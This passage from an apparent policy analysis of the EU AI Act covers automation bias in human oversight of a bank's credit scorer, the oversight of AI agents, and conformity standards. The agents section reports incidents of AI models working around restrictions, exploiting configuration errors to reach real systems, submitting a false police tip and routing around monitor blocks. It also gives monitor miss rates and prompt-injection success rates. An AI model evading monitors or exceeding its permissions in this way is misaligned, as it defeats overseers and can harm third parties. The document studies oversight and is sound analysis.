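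Overseers may not change their decisions even when an explanation exposes a fault in the system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see that the generic model marked women down for being women, but they followed it as often as they followed the fair one.

### Remedies

Training is the most obvious remedy. General expertise seems to offer little protection. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' experience made no difference, and in the Greek experiment highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark. There is more evidence for specific warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found in a series of experiments that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI system's bias, although the participants were not experts and the medical task was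 simulated. But the Joint Research Centre's professionals were explicitly warned about discrimination and still followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Warnings take little effort and are worth giving, but a bank should not assume that they work.

Another remedy is to make overseers decide before they see the advice. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), this is the best-studied change to how people work with such systems, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance, although people preferred designs that did not require it. Schlicker and colleagues asked half of their physicians to decide first and found no benefit. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

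The physicians' unaided answers had not become worse, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the system, so they seem to have wrongly doubted themselves rather than the system. Deciding before seeing the system's advice may help people who would otherwise accept it without thinking, and do little for people who think carefully and then defer. The bank also loses most of the time that the scorer was supposed to save.

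The bank could measure oversight by slipping altered files into an officer's queue, such as a refusal based on another person's missed payment, and counting how many the officer catches. It must also include correct decisions that look surprising. An officer who overturned every decision would get a perfect score on a test that counts only caught errors, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that such a test rewards suspicion.

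Tests with planted errors need many files. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the hit rate is 60% with a margin of error of about 21 points. With 200 planted errors and the same hit rate, the margin is about 7 points. If the officer catches all 20, the formula for sensitivity gives no finite value, because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts therefore add a half to the hits and one to the total, which gives 20.5 / 21, or 98%. The results apply only to the kinds of error the bank planted. None of these experiments tested whether planted errors also keep overseers alert.

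Uncertainty displays would show the overseer which outputs are least certain. Gaube and colleagues and Schlicker and colleagues recommend them, but neither group tested them. The credit scorer already has a simple version, since a score near the cut-off is less certain than one far from it. Sending an officer only the scores near the cut-off would focus review where the scorer makes most of its mistakes, but it would miss errors far from the cut-off, such as a very low score caused by a stranger's debts. A failing system may also misreport its uncertainty. The physicians had a figure of 96% in mind while the system they were using got everything wrong.

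The effort experiment indirectly supports workload limits, as do the results for the Danish recruiters, who made more balanced choices the more closely they looked. The hours involved are another reason for limits. At ten minutes per file, reviewing all 10,000 applications would take 1,667 hours, about a year's work for one person. Reviewing only the 2,680 refusals would take 447 hours and, by the earlier calculation, do more good.

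### Proving that an overseer was biased

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, fatigue, training and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable. The company that sold the credit scorer can design a better screen, but it cannot give the bank's officers more time. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, which requires deployers to provide training and support, should also cover automation bias.

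Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply just by adding a sentence to the instructions telling overseers that people tend to rely too much on machines. That sentence would fit the article's wording, but in their view it falls short because the article requires oversight to be effective, and awareness does not make oversight effective if it changes nothing.

Because awareness is a state of mind, an authority applying their reading would probably have to show that automation bias had actually occurred, which is hard to prove. Suppose an officer confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid. The officer may have deferred to the score, or may have read the file carefully and agreed with it. The authority can't tell which from a single decision, and could tell from a series of decisions only if somebody knows which ones the officer should have overturned.

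For loans, overseers usually cannot tell which decisions were mistakes. Nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a default does not show that approving the loan was a mistake, since three in ten borrowers whose probability of repayment is accurately scored at 0.7 will default.

People may disagree about whether a system's output is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's invitation rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair if the provider has set 80% as the lowest acceptable ratio between groups. An overseer might reply that inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold that would settle the disagreement.

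Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony about working conditions is the most practical evidence for now. If the bank's logs showed that an officer confirmed 200 refusals in a row, at five seconds each, an expert could testify that nobody can review a loan file that fast. The expert would not need to know whether any of the refusals was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it too expensive to re-create an oversight process experimentally after something has gone wrong. A bank that regularly plants errors to test its officers would already have such results, from cases where it knew the right answers in advance.

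They also warn that providers may overcompensate. Because the Act mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to override them. The Joint Research Centre's professionals overrode the system without such encouragement, and in the credit example a 10% rate of mistaken overrides was enough to cancel out all the benefits.

### Whether the duty is worth keeping

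Critics argue that weak oversight is worse than none. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Ben Green, who argues that human oversight of government algorithms works as a rubber stamp. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats for faults that designers or managers caused. A loan officer with 15 seconds per file and no authority to question the scorer would be exposed to this kind of blame.

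One argument for keeping the duty is that people can still make correct decisions when a system fails badly. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment were poor at noticing the failure, but in the last block they got 58% of the cases right while the system got none right. Most studies of human-AI teams measure performance while the system is working normally, when a person can add little and has many chances to do harm, but Article 14 is also meant for times when the system fails. Sterz and colleagues also note real cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and describe the evidence overall as mixed.

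People can also use information that a system never receives. For example, an applicant whose file shows three months without income can tell a loan officer that they were on parental leave and provide a letter from their employer. A better scoring system would still lack this information, and assessing the applicant's explanation is much easier for the officer than guessing which of 10,000 accurate-looking files contain a mistake.

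The Act does not require anyone to review every credit decision, so banks may still be able to comply despite the discouraging results for case-by-case review. A bank could have officers review contested refusals and those near the cut-off, have an analyst compare approval rates and defaults across groups every month, and give both the authority to suspend the scorer. It could then plant errors to test whether the officers help. Under the narrow reading of "effectively", most banks could already comply by appointing trained staff and giving them an override. Under the purposive reading, a bank would have to show that its overseers remove more harm than they add, which would have been difficult in most of the experiments here. Until a bank has shown this, neither it nor the provider should treat the overseer as a remedy for faults they already know about.

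## Overseeing AI agents

In the experiments with doctors, teachers and bankers, a person judged a system's recommendations one at a time. An AI agent instead carries out a whole task in many linked steps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), agents break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools such as databases and web browsers, and take intermediate steps without needing a person's approval for each one.

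Suppose the bank gives its loan applications to an agent. The agent reads each application, fetches the credit record, emails the applicant about missing documents, runs the credit scorer and sends the decision. The bank gets 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 per working day. If the agent takes 30 steps on each, an officer who spent 30 seconds checking every step would need 10 hours a day.

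Some of these steps, such as emailing a credit record to a stranger, cannot be undone. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look normal. For example, the agent might email a request for a payslip to an old address on file, wait a week, record that the applicant did not reply, and refuse the loan because a document is missing. An officer who saw only the refusal would think the agent had applied the bank's rules correctly.

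Several agents can cause harm together even when each works as designed. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren gives the example of a market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them, but calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. An agent is therefore high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether people will repay a loan.

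The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the loan agent into a document reader, a scorer and a letter writer. Requiring a person to approve its actions would not make the agent low-risk either.

The draft is less clear about minor components. One paragraph lets a separable component use the Article 6(3) exemption if it does not feed into the decision. Another seems to deny the exemption to anything that is part of an agentic system, which could include a tool that only files documents. The loan agent cannot use the exemption either way, because the exemption never covers profiling, and predicting whether someone will repay is profiling.

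Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as intended and the agent as high-risk. Excluding credit decisions in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed the agent assessing borrowers. If the provider properly excluded high-risk uses but a bank adapted the agent for lending, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system.

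The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Approval before selected actions

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to require human approval before it acts. This requires a list of actions that need approval and someone with the time and knowledge to judge each request. It can prevent a harmful action, but only if that person reads the request.

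People overseeing AI agents often approve dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show how many people approve without checking. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

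The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing approval requests with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that people do tire of being asked. About half of active users had created standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and 62% had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

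People pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code proposes a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may just want something different, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, it suggests that a bank should ask its officers for approval rarely, and only on decisions they will have an opinion about. The loan agent could read files freely but need an officer's approval to refuse a loan.

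### Limited permissions

A bank can also restrict what the agent can do. It could let the agent read credit records but not change them, and send email only to addresses that applicants have confirmed. These limits work even when nobody is paying attention, so they are especially useful against irreversible actions. They do not catch the misuse of a permitted action, so an agent allowed to send refusals can still send a wrong one.

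Someone has to set an agent's limits and keep them up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Many people choose convenience instead, and nearly half of Claude Code's active users had standing rules so broad that the agent could run practically any command.

Configuration mistakes can remove a limit without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of other recent tests, which found no case of a model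 breaking through its isolation software to reach forbidden outside resources, but did find configuration errors that models had used. A bank should therefore test the limits it sets on agents as well as write them down.

### Logs, summaries and the false police tip

A log records every step an agent takes, so a reader can reconstruct a sequence such as the unanswered email and the refusal that followed. But the log reveals harm only after the harm has happened, and only if somebody reads it.

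That can take months, as a case Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The company called the real-world impact minimal.

In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic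 took more than two months to discover it. The tip did little damage because the website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

Another case took longer to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of Anthropic's models accessed outside systems during a security test in January 2026, and that the company did not discover this until August. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A bank that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.

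These incidents happened in tests and internal use, which a company may watch less closely than a product that makes decisions about customers. But few banks know as much about agents as Anthropic does. The office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, published a letter asking the company whether it had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A bank should be able to answer both questions before it uses an agent.

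Summaries give overseers less to read, but a summary written by the agent itself may leave out an important step. A model's written reasoning can similarly omit the real reason for an answer. Ordinary software can produce a safer summary by counting events in the log, such as unanswered emails followed by refusals, although it will find only the patterns it was programmed to count.

### Stop functions

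Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. This is easy for a credit-scoring system, because the bank can stop using the scores. It is harder for an agent, which may be halfway through a task. If a bank officer stops the agent after it has told an applicant that the loan is approved but before it has recorded the approval, the applicant may be relying on a loan that the bank's system does not show. The provider therefore has to define safe stopping points and list unfinished tasks for staff to complete.

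A stop function prevents further harm but does not undo earlier steps, and it works only if someone notices the problem in time. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds and the officer needs five minutes to notice, the agent will have taken 30 more steps.

An automatic trigger is faster, and Anthropic now uses one in its own tests. When a monitoring program detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code has a milder version, which goes back to asking the user for approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

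### Models that flag actions for a person

A monitoring model is a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and blocks or flags the risky ones. It needs access to everything the agent does, and enough context to tell a normal action from a harmful one. For example, sending a credit record to an applicant may be fine, but sending it to the applicant's employer is not.

In Anthropic's experiment, the monitoring model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had let through. Its performance did not decline during long sessions.

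The experiment used only obviously dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of the monitor, used cases designed to make it unclear how far the user's permission went. It found that the monitor missed far more than the 17% of harmful actions that Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because the monitor did not check file edits. Anthropic has since strengthened it with help from the testing company Apollo Research, and the monitor now misses 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

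Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in outside material, such as web pages, could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. The monitor made little difference, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a better example of how much a monitor can help, since its automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19% to 6%.

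Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

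### A day's reviewing at the bank

Anthropic reported that the earlier version missed 17% of harmful steps and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 of the loan agent's 1,200 daily steps were harmful, a monitoring model with those error rates would flag about eight harmful steps and five harmless ones a day.

| What the officer reviews | Amount per day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
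| Every step | 1,200 steps | 30 seconds | 10 hours |
| Every refusal before it goes out | 11 refusals | 10 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Steps the monitor flags | 13 steps | 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Two whole cases chosen at random | 60 steps | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |

Reading every step takes the most time and might catch the fewest harmful steps. An officer who did as badly as Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests would catch one harmful step every two days. The monitor would catch about eight a day but miss about 425 a year.

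The random cases would help the bank estimate that number. Checking two a day would cover 500 a year, or 5% of all applications, and these would contain about 21 of the 425 missed steps. If the officer recognised all 21, the bank could estimate the yearly total with a margin of error of about 180. Reading a whole case might also help the officer notice harm that arises from a series of steps.

### Whether watching the flags is effective oversight

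It is unclear whether an officer who sees only the flagged steps "effectively" oversees the agent, as Article 14 requires. It can be argued that they do, because the article lets the provider build oversight measures into the system and does not require anyone to look at every step. Legislators wrote such a requirement into the Act where they wanted a person to check each result, as with remote biometric identification.

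The article's purpose also supports this answer. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' refusals to the monitor's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Requiring an officer to read everything would take the bank 10 hours a day and protect applicants very little.

The argument against this is that the officer would lack some of the abilities that Article 14 lists. They could not reverse a harmful step that the monitor had missed, because they would not know about it. They also could not tell whether the monitor was failing, since a day with few flags could mean that the agent had worked well or that the monitor had missed problems. Relying on the monitor's flags to decide when to distrust the agent would itself be a form of automation bias.

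Monitoring can also reduce a person's contact with the agent. When the monitor blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way to continue without asking the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. That saves time, but it gives people fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

Monitors may also become less reliable as agents improve. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

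The argument against is more convincing when the officer sees only flags, at least on the purposive reading of "effectively". On the narrow reading, a trained officer with a list of flags and a stop button might be enough. The bank could address the problem without making the officer read everything. The officer could review all refusals, the flagged steps and two random cases, which would take just under three and a half hours a day. The bank should also give the officer access to the full logs and the authority to stop the agent. The officer would then see some of what the monitor misses, and the bank could measure the monitor's miss rate on its own loan files, since a rate from software development may not apply to them.

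## How compliance is shown and checked

Before selling the credit scorer, the provider must record its work on bias, explanations and oversight in a file that the AI Act calls technical documentation. Under the wording of Article 11 that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, this file must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give authorities what they need to assess it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the training data, the oversight measures and the test results. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

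### Assessment before sale

The provider then needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements. For credit scoring, hiring and most other Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. Article 43(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, prescribes "internal control" without a notified body, meaning an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the steps. For the credit scorer, they work like this:

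1. The provider checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17.
2. It reads its own technical documentation and decides whether the scorer meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It checks that the way it developed the scorer, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the scorer in an EU database, without anyone outside the company having to read the file first.

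Biometric systems face a stricter rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes itself). Otherwise, they must use a notified body. The shortage of finished standards therefore leads to more outside checks on biometric systems, but not on credit scorers, whose providers assess themselves with or without a standard.

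AI systems in products such as medical devices go through the assessment that product law already requires, often by a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers can do this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### Inspections and fines

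Once the scorer is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it. For systems that banks use in lending, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties are not yet in force.

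Article 74 gives inspectors full access to the documentation and the training and test data they need for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documents are insufficient. Even if the scorer complies with the Act, an authority can order the provider to change it under Article 82 if it endangers people's rights.

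Article 99, as adopted in 2024, caps fines for breaching the main high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A software company of that size with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000, while a bank with a turnover of €5 billion could pay up to €150 million. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Article 99 sets no fixed cap for breaches of the right to an explanation, so national law determines the penalty for ignoring a refused applicant who asks for one.

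### What a harmonised standard does

A provider that assesses itself has to decide what "sufficiently representative" or "effectively" means. Harmonised standards are supposed to help by turning the law's requirements into technical specifications. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request through a joint committee, JTC 21.

Following a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission explains that authorities then have to disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so it would not stop a refused applicant from suing the bank for discrimination.

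Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the other standards as still in development.

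| Standard | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| Draft on data sets | Data quality and governance | In development |
| prEN 18229 series | Includes transparency and human oversight | In development |

The new standard EN 18286 changes rather little for the credit scorer, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard supports a presumption that the provider has the procedures Article 17 requires, but not that the loan data are representative or that bank staff can oversee the scorer. A provider could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still train on records that overstate group B's defaults.

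Even that presumption has a small legal flaw. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption in Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out quality management in Article 17. However, the Omnibus added a sentence to Article 40 that also refers to a presumption for the later articles, so a challenge would probably fail.

### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

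The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. These delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The Commission could not simply adopt the international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO management standards define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, which for a bank might mean losing money on bad loans, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people, including those wrongly refused a loan.

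In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already involved in the work would finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would give final comments, and the drafts would then go to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others can respond. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standards without a final vote.

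Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. For example, if an equality body pointed out that the draft on bias ignored combined characteristics, the Commission could still cite the draft and providers could rely on it until it was corrected. CEN and CENELEC defend the procedure as a temporary answer to urgent demand. This is reasonable if the next version follows quickly, but a company that has built its processes around the first version will be reluctant to see it change.

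### Processes or thresholds

EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. A process standard like this can require a provider to have a procedure for testing its data without specifying what result is good enough.

The contents of the unfinished standards are harder to predict because work in progress is confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The title of the draft on bias refers to "measures and requirements for managing bias", which suggests that the standard is more likely to specify metrics and procedures than a maximum gap.

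The European Commission's checklist for deciding whether to cite a standard requires that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were.

But a test can be precise without having a pass mark. A standard could specify exactly how to calculate approval rates and their margins of error, so that any two inspectors would find the same 14-point gap in the credit scorer's decisions. The provider would then have to justify the gap. This would be an improvement, because providers could no longer choose whichever metric looked best.

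Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This is awkward for human oversight, because a standard could cover a stop button thoroughly but include little about a loan officer's training and workload.

### Who should write the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the standards are made. It argued that, under earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the standards become part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, make consultants name their clients and ensure a better balance of interests.

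The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes do not have to be public. It considered a central role for industry reasonable because companies have the technical expertise and are the main users of standards. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weak evidence against the complaint because the Commission has no official figures, the membership list it can access shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a headcount cannot show who did most of the drafting.

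Consumer and trade union groups take part in standard-setting, with EU funding. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes EN 18286 for translating the law into processes that people can verify. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost of the work and the time it takes.

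Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because the standards could affect fundamental rights, in a letter published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness.

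A deeper objection is that private bodies should not settle questions of fundamental rights at all. A system that scores applicants usually cannot satisfy every fairness metric, so even the seemingly technical choice of which one providers must report favours some applicants over others. Defenders can answer that the legislators set the aims, the Commission checks the result, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard even after its citation. They add that providers need certainty, and that no single threshold would suit lending, hiring and medicine.

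Critics also complain that process standards certify paperwork. This is a fair description of what a quality management standard can prove, but it is hard to reconcile with the objection to private bodies making decisions about rights. A private committee that set the largest permissible gap between ethnic groups would be making a much bigger decision about rights than one that told providers how to measure the gap. Someone who wants binding thresholds and distrusts private bodies should want a public body to set them. The Act allows this through common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

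### What an inspector could verify

An inspector who opens the credit scorer's file in 2028 could check some of its claims from the file alone, but would have to run the scorer or visit the bank to check others.

| | From the file | With the data or the model | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | What the provider tested, on how many people, and the reported gap | Whether the gap is correct, and whether some labels look wrong | How staff recorded missed payments |
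| Explanations | The method, the background data and the reported stability | Whether an explanation matches how the scorer behaves | What refused applicants received |
| Oversight | The controls and instructions supplied to the bank | Whether the override and stop functions work | Whether officers catch errors |

A reader can check the file's figures against each other. If the provider estimates that 60% of group B would repay, and that the scorer approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, the group's approval rate must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. If the file gives 70%, at least one of the figures is wrong. This check would not catch biased repayment records, because the figures could still agree.

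With the test data and the scorer, the inspector could repeat the provider's test and find out whether the provider reported the gap honestly. A test on new applicants would be stronger evidence but would need large samples. With 300 people from each group, the margin of error on a 14-point gap would be about 7 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,800 people from each group.

The inspector may be unable to repeat the test if group B is an ethnic minority. Article 4a requires the provider to delete data on ethnic origin once it has corrected the bias, so by 2028 the file may contain approval rates for each group but no records from which to recalculate them. An independent auditor could solve this by repeating the test before the data is deleted, but the same article seems to forbid that, because it bars other parties from accessing the data. These rules protect applicants' privacy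 but make claims about bias harder to verify. The provider can still keep the totals and the code.

Explanations are easier to check, and the inspector doesn't need the source code. The bank can supply a sample of 50 letters telling applicants what would have changed the decision. The inspector enters the changed details into the scorer and checks whether it approves the loan. If it does in all 50 cases, the share of wrong letters is very likely below 6%. This works only if the provider has kept the version of the scorer that made those decisions, since a retrained one may give different results.

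The provider's file is least useful for checking oversight, because the provider completes it before the bank's officers start work. The bank's logs can show whether officers rushed their reviews, but not whether they caught any mistakes. To learn that, the inspector would have to ask for the results of tests with planted errors, and the Act does not explicitly require the bank to run such tests.
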